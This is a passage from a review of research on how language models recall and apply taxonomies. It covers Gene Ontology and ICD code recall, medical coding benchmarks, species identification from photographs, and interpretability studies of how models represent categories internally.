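Two other results are consistent with this. In TaxoGlimpse's yes/no questions about organisms, GPT-4 was much worse at rejecting close false parents than distant ones. The much newer GPT-5.6 Sol scores only about 75% on Vaidya and colleagues' questions, in which the wrong options are nearly copies of the right answer. This second comparison is looser because choosing between definitions is a different task from naming a parent.

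No published result separates the effect of the wrong options from the effect of the fields. OntoURL contains no shopping taxonomy, so its high scores don't contradict the gap between everyday and specialist taxonomies. Models might score 98% on shopping categories if the wrong options were this distant from the right answer. OntoURL's ontologies of food, music and video games would allow a rough comparison with biology, but Zhang and colleagues don't chart scores for any of them. Anyone could calculate those scores, because the questions are public.

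A cleaner experiment could compare the Human Disease Ontology, which both OntoURL and the benchmark of Vaidya and colleagues use, with Google's shopping categories. For each taxonomy, a researcher would write two versions of every is-a question, one with distant wrong options and one with siblings of the true parent, and give all four sets to the same models. The difference between versions would measure the effect of the wrong options. The difference between taxonomies under each version would show how much the gap between everyday and specialist fields depends on the choice of wrong options.

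## Recall of medical codes and ontology identifiers

The tests described so far use names, which often contain clues to their categories. The Gene Ontology also gives each category an identifier, such as GO:0001822 for kidney development and GO:0060993 for the closely related process of kidney morphogenesis. These numbers can't be inferred from knowledge of kidneys, so a model that gives the right one almost certainly memorized it from training data where it appeared with the name.

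Codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) are a partial exception. In ICD-10, cholera is A00, and its first subtype, "Cholera due to Vibrio cholerae 01, biovar cholerae", is A00.0. The letter A places both among the infectious diseases, and the codes from A00 to A09 all stand for intestinal infections. A model that has learned this scheme can identify A00.0 as an intestinal infection even if that code did not appear in its training data, but it must have memorized what the last character means to identify the subtype.

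### Four models and four sets of identifiers

In *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?*, Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues (2024) gave models the name of a category and asked for its identifier, with no worked examples. They used all 42,854 categories of the Gene Ontology, all 15,543 of the anatomy ontology Uberon, and 11,494 from ICD-10, whose longest codes they left out to save money. They also sampled 30,000 of the about 100 million items in Wikidata, a general database. An answer counted as correct only if the whole identifier was right.

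| Resource | Pythia-12B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene Ontology | 0.67% | 1.40% | 6.11% | 12.70% |
| Uberon | 0.00% | 0.03% | 0.35% | 1.29% |
| ICD-10 | 0.61% | 6.48% | 24.87% | 37.49% |
| Wikidata | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.26% | 0.73% |

GPT-4 recalls more than a third of ICD disease codes but fewer than one in a hundred Wikidata identifiers, even though Wikidata covers many familiar things. This departs from the usual pattern, in which models know everyday fields better than specialist ones. People often write about Wikidata's subjects without mentioning its identifiers, whereas doctors and insurers use ICD codes in their daily work.

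Identifiers that don't exist made up 30% of GPT-4's errors on ICD-10 and 8% of its errors on the Gene Ontology. The remaining errors were mostly real identifiers for other categories, so a program that only checked whether an identifier exists would miss them. The weakest model, Pythia-12B, gave 30 different answers to all 15,543 questions about Uberon.

When GPT-4 gave the wrong Gene Ontology identifier, it often belonged to a term close in meaning to the one in the question. Bombieri and colleagues compared the two terms' names by dividing the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both names. "Heart valve morphogenesis" and "heart trabecula morphogenesis" share two of four words, which gives 0.5. The average was 0.34 for GPT-4's errors and 0.15 for Pythia's. Some overlap would occur by chance, because many names in the ontology contain stock phrases such as "regulation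 of", but the gap between the models suggests that GPT-4 had partly learned which identifiers go with which subjects. An exact-match score does not measure this partial knowledge.

### Recall and the number of web pages

To find out why models recall some identifiers and not others, Bombieri and colleagues used Google to count the web pages that contain both a category's exact name and its identifier. They sorted the categories of the Gene Ontology and ICD-10 into 50 groups by page count, from lowest to highest, and compared each group's average accuracy with its rank. The rank correlations ranged from 0.85 to 0.99 for the Gene Ontology and from 0.69 to 0.93 for ICD-10. In some of the groups with the highest page counts, GPT-4 recalled every Gene Ontology identifier.

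These correlations are for groups of categories and would be much lower for single categories. If recall rose evenly from 0% in the rarest of 50 equal groups to 25% in the most common, the correlation between the groups' ranks and their average accuracy would be close to 1. For individual categories it would be only about 0.2, because the model would miss three out of four even in the most common group.

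Web counts are also an indirect measure of training data, which the makers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini don't publish. Pythia allows a better check because its developers say its training text included a large collection of PubMed articles. The number of PubMed pages containing both name and identifier correlates at 0.87 with Pythia's accuracy on the Gene Ontology, again by group. For Uberon, 15,494 of the 15,543 identifiers don't appear in PubMed, and Pythia recalled none.

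The correlation between popularity and recall makes it unlikely that the models learned mostly from a copy of the ontology. A copy lists every category, common or rare, so the models should have recalled them all about equally well. The correlation is weaker evidence that extra mentions improve recall, since common categories may also have shorter or simpler names. Bombieri and colleagues also run a Granger test, which checks whether earlier values in one series help to predict later values in another. But groups sorted by popularity have no time order, so the test adds little evidence about cause. A more direct experiment would train the same model twice, with and without the pages that mention certain identifiers.

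Their last experiment offers a way to spot unreliable answers without an answer key. They put each question to a model several times, either in five languages or at eleven settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is. If *M* prompts produce *U* different answers, the consistency score is

1 − (U − 1) / (M − 1)

Consistency is 1 when all the answers agree and 0 when they all differ. For GPT-3.5 on the Gene Ontology, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.95 when consistency was measured across temperatures and 0.85 when it was measured across languages. Repeating the identical prompt at the lowest temperature did not help, because the model gave the same wrong answer each time.

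### Exposure, depth and direction in newer models

Recall was still low in two 2025 studies of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, both released in 2024. *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) tested the models on the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), which covers signs and symptoms of disease, and on the part of the Gene Ontology that covers locations in the cell. GPT-4o recalled 8.8% of the 18,988 HPO identifiers and 17.8% of the 4,023 identifiers for cell locations. The largest Llama 3.1 model recalled 9.3% and 16.7%.

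Unlike Bombieri and colleagues, they predicted success for each category separately, using logistic regression with nine features. The best predictors reflected how often people use the category or its identifier, for instance to label a disease or protein in a database. Depth in the tree contributed little. This is some evidence that depth itself isn't what makes narrow categories hard, though recalling an identifier is a different task from judging an is-a link.

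For a model to recall an identifier, the identifier itself has to be common in text, not just the name it stands for. HPO names appear in 30,903 biomedical articles on average, and the names of cell locations in 3,962. But HPO identifiers appear in only 1.1 articles on average, compared with 9.9 for cell locations, and the models did better on cell locations.

Hier and colleagues found that 40% of the HPO categories had never been used in databases to describe a disease, and 54% of the cell locations had never been used to describe a protein. The models got fewer than one in two hundred of these unused categories right. Recall on the categories in use must therefore have been about 15% for HPO and between 36% and 39% for cell locations.

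*From Memorization to Generalization* (Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) tested both directions and added a third set, which pairs each protein's name with its gene symbol. The scores are for GPT-4o.

| Set | From name to identifier | From identifier to name |
|---|---|---|
| HPO | 8.8% | 0.2% |
| Cell locations | 35.6% | 18.4% |
| Proteins and genes | 95.3% | 59.7% |

The 35.6% is twice the figure in the other study, probably because this set has only 1,839 cell locations, about as many as are in use. Pericharla and colleagues suggest that models are worse at giving the name for an identifier than the identifier for a name because articles usually give the name first, and models learn to predict what comes next. The scoring may also contribute, because a name had to match exactly and a correct synonym would count as an error, whereas an identifier has only one right form.

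After fine-tuning on 200 pairs from each set, a small Llama 3.1 model learned the identifiers for 77% of the cell locations it had trained on. Of those left out of training, only 0.7% became correct and 1.8% became wrong. The model could apply what it had learned to new gene symbols, because many of them abbreviate the protein's name. SOD1, for example, stands for superoxide dismutase 1. Of the symbols left out of training, 7.0% became correct and 4.6% became wrong, a small net gain.

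The same training barely helped with HPO, where the model learned 2.5% of the pairs it had practised. Pericharla and colleagues attribute this to how rarely HPO identifiers appeared in the original training text. However, *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models* reports that more training on ICD-10 codes raised exact matches from under 1% to 97%. The training used 74,260 pairs of codes and descriptions, roughly the whole United States list. The low scores of models without this training therefore don't mean that a model can't store a list of this size.

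Pericharla and colleagues also compared the small Llama model's internal representations of names and identifiers before fine-tuning. The representation of a protein's name was slightly more similar to that of the matching gene symbol (0.54) than to those of other symbols (0.48). They found no such difference for HPO terms or cell locations, but the model could recall only 0.4% of the HPO identifiers and 2.4% of those for cell locations, so there was little reason to expect one. The same comparison would be more informative in a model that can recall these identifiers.

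### Choosing the right description for a code

*MedConceptsQA* (Ben Shoham and Rappoport, 2024) tests whether models can pick the correct description of a medical code from four options. It has more than 800,000 questions from five vocabularies: the ICD-9 and ICD-10 diagnosis codes, the ICD-9 and ICD-10 procedure codes, and ATC, a classification of drugs.

Ben Shoham and Rappoport set the difficulty of questions by treating each vocabulary as a tree and counting the links between the right code and the wrong ones. They draw the wrong descriptions at random from the whole vocabulary for easy questions, from codes three to five links away for medium questions, and from codes exactly two links away (siblings, grandparents or grandchildren) for hard questions. The table gives GPT-4's scores without worked examples in the prompt; guessing would score 25%. The model answered each sample of 250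 questions three times.

| Vocabulary | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-9-CM diagnoses | 95.3% | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| ICD-10-CM diagnoses | 94.3% | 54.5% | 56.4% |
| ATC drugs | 57.9% | 45.3% | 33.6% |
| ICD-9 procedures | 54.0% | 40.1% | 35.7% |
| ICD-10 procedures | 30.0% | 42.3% | 34.9% |

The easy diagnosis questions mainly test the start of the code. Given an injury code, a model that has learned which letters or numbers stand for injuries can reject three random diseases without recognising the exact code. On hard questions the codes usually share their first characters, so this helps much less. GPT-4 scored 56.4% on the hard ICD-10-CM questions, which is 42% of the way from chance to a perfect score.

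On ICD-10 procedure codes, GPT-4 does worse at the easy level than at the medium level, by more than the margins of error. Ben Shoham and Rappoport don't explain this, and their general statement that the levels get steadily harder is true only of the averages.

GPT-4 averaged 52.5% across all vocabularies and difficulty levels. None of the models specialised for medicine did reliably better than chance, which Ben Shoham and Rappoport take as evidence that such models don't understand medical codes. Their error analysis casts doubt on this conclusion, because on easy ICD-9-CM questions Meditron-70B almost always answered B and Meerkat-7B never answered C. A model that always picks the same letter will score about 25% even if it knows every code. BioBERT and Clinical-Longformer, also in the comparison, were not designed to write answers.

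GPT-4's score on easy ICD-9 procedures rose from 54% to 80% when the prompt included four solved questions, which is another sign that the form of the question matters. As with OntoURL's hierarchy task, the initial score understated the model's knowledge.

### Ordered, shuffled and fake codes

A model can't eliminate wrong options when it has to write a code's description itself. Lee and Lindsey (2024), in *Can Large Language Models abstract Medical Coded Language?*, tested eight models from early 2024 this way, starting with the names of chapters, the broadest divisions of the classification. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 3, Mistral and MedLlama2 named every ICD chapter correctly. On chapters of procedure and laboratory codes, GPT-4 scored 100% and GPT-3.5 scored 94%, but none of the others scored above 18%.

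Next, the models had to describe individual diagnosis codes, listed either in order from a single chapter or shuffled from several. Every model did noticeably better on the ordered lists. A model that can identify one code in an ordered list can infer that the neighbouring codes are for related conditions, so shuffled lists are a better test of recall for each code.

Lee and Lindsey scored these descriptions with BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, so it is hard to say how many answers were right. A description of a left shin fracture would be very similar to one of a right shin fracture, but it would be the wrong diagnosis. Lee and Lindsey also found that most models' errors were concentrated in rare codes, which agrees with the results on web counts.

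In the last test, the models received a mix of real and fake codes, with instructions to describe only the real ones. Some of the fakes were made by altering the final digit. GPT-4 left out 36% of the fakes. The other models left out none, and most of them invented a diagnosis for every fake code. When asked directly to pick out the fakes, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 found 45% of them, and most of the others found 27%.

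These percentages probably come from very few codes, since 27%, 36% and 45% match three, four and five correct answers out of 11. If so, GPT-4's lead in not describing fake codes comes from four codes. The test still shows a real risk, because a typing error can turn a valid code into one that doesn't exist, and most of these models would have described it anyway.

### Why GPT-4's scores on ICD range from 34% to 100%

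GPT-4 correctly answered 92% of TaxoGlimpse's hard questions about the names in ICD-10-CM. In *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024) gave it the official descriptions of 15,950 codes from the same classification, and it returned the right code for only 34%. The results don't conflict, because the second test required GPT-4 to recall the codes, while TaxoGlimpse's questions were about names.

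| Test | What the model receives | What it must supply | GPT-4 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxoGlimpse, hard | Two names | Whether one is a type of the other | 92% | 50% |
| Lee and Lindsey, chapters | A chapter's code | The chapter's name | 100% | Near 0% |
| MedConceptsQA, easy | A code and four unrelated descriptions | The right description | 94% | 25% |
| MedConceptsQA, hard | A code and four related descriptions | The right description | 56% | 25% |
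| Bombieri and colleagues | A name | The exact code, if short | 37% | Near 0% |
| Soroush and colleagues | A description | The exact code | 34% | Near 0% |

The studies used different versions of GPT-4 and different selections of codes, so small differences in the table mean little. The large differences arise because the tests require different knowledge. The first test requires knowing diseases and how they are grouped, but no codes. The chapter names and the easy questions require knowing the broad outline of the coding system, and the last three tests require knowing particular codes. Like a doctor, a model can know that cholera is an intestinal infection without knowing that its code is A00.

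GPT-4's errors support this account. When Soroush and colleagues measured the longest run of correct digits in each wrong code, three was the most common length in most of the cases they examined. *Automated Translation of Chronic Disease Diagnosis Codes* reports a similar result for a different task, in which GPT-4 converted 1,272 codes from the Canadian version of ICD-10 to ICD-9-CM. With the best prompt, it got 49% of the full codes right and 84% of the first three digits, which identify the family of diseases.

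Some of the errors are minor. *Despite AI Advancements, Human Oversight Remains Essential* (2024), Mount Sinai's announcement of the study by Soroush and colleagues, gives an example in which GPT-4 returned the code for "nodular prostate" instead of "nodular prostate without urinary obstruction". Exact-match scoring counts this error the same as a code for an unrelated condition.

The 34% figure also gives very rare codes the same weight as codes that a hospital uses every day. Soroush and colleagues drew a second sample of 200 ICD-10-CM codes in proportion to their use in the hospital's records. In this sample, 78% of GPT-4's answers were the right code or one with an equivalent meaning. The 34% estimates how much of the code list GPT-4 had memorised, while the 78% is closer to how often it would be right about the codes that come up in practice.

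The TaxoGlimpse paper suggested that models do well on ICD-10-CM because its classification was in their training data. Bombieri and colleagues' recall results make this more plausible, because ICD-10 had the most web pages per code and the highest recall of the four resources they tested. The results don't confirm it, because a page that pairs a disease with its code may not mention the disease's parent category.

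### Choosing from a supplied list

Newer models do well when they choose a code from a list of candidates rather than recall it. *Large language models as medical code selectors* tested 33 models on 437 clinical expressions in Brazilian Portuguese, using a search engine to find candidate codes from the International Classification of Primary Care for each expression. Twenty-eight of the models had an F1 score above 0.8. Its 2025 preprint lists OpenAI's o3 at 0.89, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.86, and Google's Gemma 3, with only 4 billion parameters, at 0.83.

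A model that small is unlikely to have memorised anywhere near as many codes as o3, so the narrow gap suggests that this task depends little on recall. These scores therefore can't show whether 2025 models remember more codes than GPT-4 did. Testing that would require asking them the original questions without the search engine or web access.

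## Placing clinical cases, foods and photographed species in a taxonomy

In the tests described so far, a model starts from the name or code of a category. Several other studies give models patient records or photographs of animals and plants, which are closer to what hospital coders and naturalists start from. These studies also test reading or seeing, so a wrong category doesn't by itself show that a model lacks knowledge of the taxonomy. Yuan, Shing and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, describe a model that added a diabetes code because it misread an ordinary haemoglobin result in a patient's note as haemoglobin A1c, a test used to detect diabetes.

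### Hospital records, from category to full code

In *Evaluating Hierarchical Clinical Document Classification Using Reasoning-Based LLMs*, Mustafa, Naseem and Rahimi Azghadi (2025) gave eleven models 1,500 discharge summaries, the reports hospitals write when patients leave. Each model had to give the ICD-10 codes for the patient's main diagnosis and any other diagnoses. The summaries came from MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records, with 150 for each of ten frequent codes. The table shows F1 scores for all diagnoses together, first for the category (such as I25, chronic ischaemic heart disease), then for the subcategory (I25.4) and the full code (I25.42). Mustafa and colleagues did not score the broader chapters and blocks.

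| Model | Category | Subcategory | Full code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.1% | 27.4% | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 31.4% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.2% | 15.6% | 11.9% |
| Qwen QWQ | 22.4% | 10.0% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o | 21.5% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.4% | 9.6% | 7.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17.3% | 6.5% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 13.8% | 8.3% | 4.3% |

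Scores were almost certain to fall from the category to the full code, because a model that gets I25.42 right also gets credit for I25.4 and I25. TaxoGlimpse scores, by contrast, can rise towards the leaves because each level has its own questions. The size of the fall in the coding scores is more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for full codes is 61% of its score for categories, while Qwen QWQ's is only 17%.

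Mustafa and colleagues conclude that reasoning models do better on average, scoring 26% at the category level against 22% for the others. Most of that lead comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other four reasoning models average 22.2%, against 21.6% for the six non-reasoning models, and fall slightly behind them on full codes. Results are also mixed for the two closest pairs, as DeepSeek's reasoning model beats its ordinary one, but Gemini 2.0 Flash does better without "Thinking".

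The models saw only a list of medical terms that a program had extracted from each summary, with a count for each term and a note of whether the summary affirmed or denied it. Such a list loses much of the story of why the patient came to hospital, which is needed to identify the main diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model at identifying the main diagnosis, scored only 16.3% at the category level. Mustafa and colleagues cite agreement of up to 87% between human coders, but a fair comparison would give the models and the coders the same input, either the full text or the lists.

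Results for single codes suggest other causes of error. On summaries sampled for heart attacks (I21), DeepSeek Chat scored 41% for the category of the main diagnosis and 0% for the subcategory, so it recognised many of the heart attacks but never gave the right type. On summaries sampled for "other medical care" (Z51), every model scored 0% for the main diagnosis, possibly because the models named the illness instead of the treatment the patient came for. If so, they misapplied a coding rule but may have understood the illness.

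### Partial credit for a wrong diagnosis

Scoring only exact matches gives a model no credit for a diagnosis close to the correct one. *H-DDx* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores diagnoses by how much of their path through the ICD-10 tree they share with the correct diagnoses. It replaces each diagnosis with a set containing its own code and every category above it. For example, bronchiectasis, a lasting widening of the airways, becomes the set of J47, the section J40–J47 and the chapter J00–J99.

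Suppose bronchiectasis is the only right diagnosis and a model gives only one answer. Bronchitis (J40) is in the same section and chapter, so two of its three codes match and its F1 is 2 × 2 / (3 + 3), or 0.67. Pneumonia (J18) shares only the chapter and scores 0.33. A pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung, scores 0 because ICD-10 places it among diseases of the circulation. The score reflects how close two conditions are in the ICD-10 tree, which can differ from how similar they look to a doctor.

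In the actual test, each model lists five possible diagnoses, and the answer key also contains several. One case describes a 48-year-old woman with cystic fibrosis whose final diagnosis is bronchiectasis. The key also lists bronchitis, a lung tumour, tuberculosis and fluid in the lungs. Together with the categories above them, these diagnoses make 13 codes. MediPhi, a small model with medical training, gave the following list.

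| MediPhi's diagnosis | Codes it adds to the set | Codes also in the key |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 3 | 1 (the chapter of respiratory diseases) |
| Bronchitis | 2 more | 2 |
| Tuberculosis | 2 | 2 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 3 | 0 |
| Lung cancer | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 15 | 8 |

Precision is 8/15 and recall is 8/13, so the score is 2 × 8 / (15 + 13), or 0.571. GPT-4o's list included bronchiectasis, the final diagnosis, but only three of its 16 codes were in the key, so its score is 2 × 3 / (16 + 13), or 0.207.

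Lim and colleagues regard this as a strength of the score, since MediPhi's list as a whole is closer to the key. It also means that a model can miss the patient's disease and score almost three times as high as one that finds it. MediPhi's credit comes from the three conditions that its list shares with the key, not from near misses. Lim and colleagues say that it also earned credit for pneumonia because pneumonia is in the same chapter as bronchiectasis, but bronchitis already supplies that chapter. Pneumonia therefore adds two wrong codes and no extra match, and without it MediPhi would have scored 0.615.

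Lim and colleagues tested 22 models on 730 synthetic patients. MediPhi ranked 20th by the usual measure, whether the final diagnosis appears among the five answers. It ranked second by the new score, but only about 0.02 separates second place from tenth.

Lim and colleagues also calculated the score at each level: about 60% for chapters, 40% for sections, 30% for categories and 10–20% for subcategories. Models often identify the broad kind of disease, which the study of discharge summaries could not show. The subcategory figure is probably too low, because some diagnoses in the key stop at the category, as bronchiectasis does, and because a program had to translate the models' free text into codes. Clinicians checked 101 of these translations and found 93% correct. The errors included alcoholic steatohepatitis coded as alcoholic hepatitis, a neighbouring subcategory. Lim and colleagues say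 in their main text that every error was right one level up, but their list contains exceptions, such as transient fatigue coded as heat fatigue, which is in another chapter.

### How many coding errors are near misses

Near misses matter more in clinical coding, where only the exact code is valid for billing. Yuan and colleagues had experts code 207 outpatient notes and tested models on 120 of them. They considered both siblings, such as "Hypertensive heart disease with heart failure" (I11.0) and the same disease without heart failure (I11.9), and cousins, which share a grandparent but not a parent.

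Yuan and colleagues don't report how many of the errors are siblings or cousins of the correct code, but their scores allow an estimate. The later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an F1 of 43.0 when only exact codes count. The score rises to 49.6 when a match one level up is enough, which accepts siblings, and to 53.8 when a match two levels up is enough, which also accepts cousins. These near misses account for 10.8 of the 57 points it lacked, or 19%. The same calculation gives 22% for Claude 3 Haiku. F1 points are not a direct count of errors, but about a fifth of the shortfall seems to come from near misses. Yuan and colleagues call the share substantial, which is fair, although most of the shortfall has other causes.

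Those causes include unnecessary codes. The models often coded a symptom, such as difficulty walking, when the note listed the slipped disc that explained it. They also coded conditions that the doctor only suspected, which the outpatient coding rules discourage. A prompt with detailed guidance and step-by-step reasoning raised the score of the earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 39.8 to 55.6. This gain was larger than the one the later version got from counting near misses as correct.

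In some near misses, the model classifies the condition correctly but recalls the wrong code. For example, one model correctly described pain in the left knee but gave the code for the right knee. The later Claude 3.5 Sonnet could usually tell similar conditions apart when it didn't have to recall the code. When it had to choose the right code from among its siblings, it succeeded 82.5% of the time with codes alone and 88.3% with descriptions alone.

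Yuan and colleagues added this choice as a second step, in which a model reviews each code alongside its relatives in the classification. The step raised Claude 3 Haiku's score from 41.6 to 47.2 but left that of the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with its better prompt, at about 55.5. The step works only if the right code is among the relatives, but a longer list of relatives also contains more plausible wrong codes.

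### Photographed species at six ranks

*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents Bio-VQA, a biology benchmark for models that accept images as well as text. Its taxonomic part uses 100,000 photographs, 10,000 from each of ten groups such as birds, mosses and fish. For each photograph, a model must name the phylum, class and so on without being given options. Reptiles have no question about order.

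The table shows the share of exact answers. The "blind guess" column gives the score for always naming the most common answer. BioCLIP-2 is a specialist model for identifying species.

| Rank | Blind guess | Average of 18 models | Best of the 18 | BioCLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phylum | 50.0% | 72.5% | 91.1% | 92.5% |
| Class | 10.0% | 54.5% | 73.1% | 87.4% |
| Order | 11.1% | 54.1% | 75.7% | 82.1% |
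| Family | 6.0% | 38.2% | 61.2% | 77.5% |
| Genus | 3.5% | 24.7% | 44.4% | 69.1% |
| Scientific name | 0.1% | 12.3% | 26.9% | 54.4% |

Half the photographs show chordates, the phylum that includes all vertebrates, so a high score for phylum is less impressive than it seems. Always guessing "chordate" would be right half the time, and three of the 18 models scored below that. Guessing rarely works at the narrow ranks, and the decline in scores there is real.

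The lowest rank is the hardest here, unlike in TaxoGlimpse. That fits the explanation based on shared names, since a photograph gives the model no name to match. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shared names, because identifying a species from a photograph is also a much harder task.

Much of the difficulty may lie in the photographs. BioCLIP-2 gets only 54.4% of scientific names right, even though it was trained on the collection the photographs came from and chooses from a fixed list of species. Rayeed and colleagues point out that some species look identical in a single photograph. A model could have learned where such a species belongs in the taxonomy and still fail to name it. Giving the same models the species' names in writing and asking for the higher ranks would show how much of the decline comes from vision.

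Bio-VQA also provides evidence on whether narrow categories are hard because they are deep in the taxonomy or because they are rare. Rayeed and colleagues divided the categories at each rank into common, medium and rare, by the number of images in the source collection. Averaged over the 18 models and two versions of BioCLIP-2, accuracy falls from 58% for common families to 27% for rare families, and from 44% for common genera to 17% for rare genera. Rarity therefore matters even within a rank, and common genera are easier than rare families. Image counts are only a rough guide to what the general models saw in training.

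Whether larger models help mainly at broad ranks depends on whether we measure the gain in points or as a percentage of the smaller model's score. InternVL3 gains 18.7 points on class and 6.5 on scientific name between its 8-billion and 38-billion-parameter versions, and Rayeed and colleagues conclude that size helps mostly with broad categories. As a percentage of the smaller model's score, the gain is about 37% for class and 52% for scientific name.

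The models averaged 3.9% when they had to produce a common name unaided and 64.5% when they chose from four options. Rayeed and colleagues infer that the models know the names but can't retrieve them. Some of the gain must come from guessing and elimination, though, since guessing alone would give 25%. The researchers draw the wrong options at random from the same taxonomic class as the right answer, so the 64.5% doesn't measure how well models distinguish close relatives. A sparrow's alternatives are all birds, but they could include an owl and a duck, which a model can reject without knowing one sparrow from another.

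### Right answers under an older classification

On average, the models score almost as well on order as on class, and nine of the 18 do better on order. Much of the reason is that Bio-VQA follows the classification of the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), an international database of species records, which no longer treats Reptilia as a class. GBIF divides reptiles into four classes, with no orders beneath them: one for lizards and snakes together, and one each for turtles, crocodiles and the tuatara. A model that gives Reptilia as the class of a snake, as many textbooks do, is therefore marked wrong.

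Rayeed and colleagues therefore report a second score that accepts older names, which raises the 18 models' average for class by about 9 points. Reptiles make up a tenth of the photographs and account for nearly all of this gain, so the models must have given the older name for almost nine reptiles in ten. On this score, only two models still do better on order than on class.

The second score may be slightly too high because "Reptilia" counts as correct for both a lizard and a crocodile. A model therefore gets full credit without making the distinction the current classification requires.

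Plants show the same problem at the phylum level, where Magnoliophyta became Tracheophyta. Among species, the green treefrog was *Hyla cinerea* until 2016 and is now *Dryophytes cinereus*. Accepting older names adds less than one point to the overall results at narrow ranks. The answers wrongly marked as errors are concentrated near the root, so correcting them makes the decline towards species steeper. Other benchmarks may differ, depending on which names have changed.

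### The middle of a food taxonomy

*FoodTaxo* (2025), a study of building and completing food taxonomies with a language model, found the middle categories hard to place. This may be compatible with a decline in accuracy towards the leaves, because placing a category in a tree is a different task from judging a proposed link. A leaf such as "lemon" needs only the right parent, while a middle category such as "citrus fruit" has to go below "fruit" and above lemons and oranges, so there are more ways to get it wrong. Middle categories could therefore be the hardest to place even if a model judges the link from citrus fruit to fruit more easily than the links below it. Scoring only the link to the parent, separately for leaves and middle categories, would show whether the findings conflict.

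Food is the most familiar subject in these studies, but the food results can't be compared with those for medicine or biology because the tasks and scoring differ. Bio-VQA does compare everyday objects with animals, but only for counting. Qwen3-VL-32B counted two to ten everyday objects exactly 94.9% of the time, and animals 41.7% of the time. An equivalent test of classification would show one model photographs of products and of species, ask for the category at each level of Google's taxonomy and of GBIF's, and then repeat the questions with written names instead of photographs. None of these studies makes that comparison, though they cover newer models and use more realistic material than TaxoGlimpse did.

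## Experiments on how models represent categories internally

Nearly all the results so far come from models' answers. A smaller group of experiments examines what a model computes while producing an answer, mostly with familiar things such as dogs, cities and countries.

Much of this work builds on *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024), a study of everyday vocabulary. It examined the fixed vectors that Gemma and Llama-3 use to score each possible next word, testing more than 900 concepts from WordNet. According to the paper, a set of alternatives such as mammal, bird and fish forms the corners of a simplex, which for three alternatives is a triangle. The direction that separates mammals from other animals is at right angles to the direction for animals in general, so a model can switch from mammal to bird without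 changing the probability it assigns to the subject being an animal. The method works only for words that the model stores as a single token, which rules out most specialist names, including *Verbascum chaixii*.

The post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the right angles and shapes appear practically everywhere, even where they should not. Right angles are common in spaces of this size, since two random directions in 2,000 dimensions are usually within a degree or two of a right angle. The geometry is therefore evidence of a stored hierarchy only if it is less clear for unrelated words.

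### Rebuilding a tree of animals

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined every layer of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed a question. They used sparse autoencoders, which convert each representation into a much longer list of numbers (here 16,384), only a few of which are active at once. Each number is called a feature, and many features each respond to a single recognisable subject.

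For each question, they kept the five strongest features at every piece of text in every layer. They linked features in neighbouring layers whose activity had a correlation above 0.9, and discarded features that were active on more than 1% of ordinary text. The remaining features formed connected groups called components. In a test on facts about countries, they switched off one country's component and boosted another's. The model then answered about the second country in 96% of trials, even though the question named the first.

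They also asked for the class, order and family of 26 animals. Gemma made mistakes, and changing its answers through the components worked poorly, so they moved these results to an appendix. The components themselves were surprisingly orderly. An animal's component for the class question was generally part of its component for the order question, which was part of its component for the family question. To compare two animals, they took the sets of features *A* and *B* in their family components and calculated the Jaccard distance:

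distance = 1 − (features in both *A* and *B*) / (features in *A* or *B* or both)

If one animal has 30 features, another has 40 and they share 20, the distance between them is 1 − 20/50, or 0.6. A clustering program then joined the closest animals into groups and the closest groups into larger ones. Deng and colleagues describe the resulting tree as reasonably accurate. It was very accurate for classes but had notable mistakes in orders and families.

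The appendix doesn't establish that Gemma held a better taxonomy than its answers showed, because it gives neither a score for the tree nor the accuracy of the answers at each rank. The answers may have shown the same decline from class to family.

The tree could also reflect general similarity. Cod and salmon belong to the same class, but they also share a habitat and a shape, and people eat both, so features for any of these would group them together. Names may also contribute, since the species that Deng and colleagues illustrate, the angelfish, has "fish" in its name. Most of their components for countries, and all those for words, began in the first layer, where a representation is still close to the word itself. Dolphins and bats would be a better test because they belong to a different class from the animals they most resemble.

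Two newer studies support the general finding. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) reports that clustering recovered an entire tree from the middle-to-late layers of two small models, Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B. On average, the deeper in the tree two members' shared category was, the more similar their representations were.

*TaxoSAE* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder with a slot for every category in a given tree. The autoencoder was trained on 18 animals and then tested on questions about 24 new ones, four from each of six groups such as mammals. It classified 12 of the new animals correctly in at least 99% of the questions about them. Most of the errors concerned sparrows, owls, goldfish, cod, ants and slugs. These are all common animals, so the small training set, with only about three animals per group, is a more likely cause than unfamiliarity.

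### Giving Amsterdam the category of Australia

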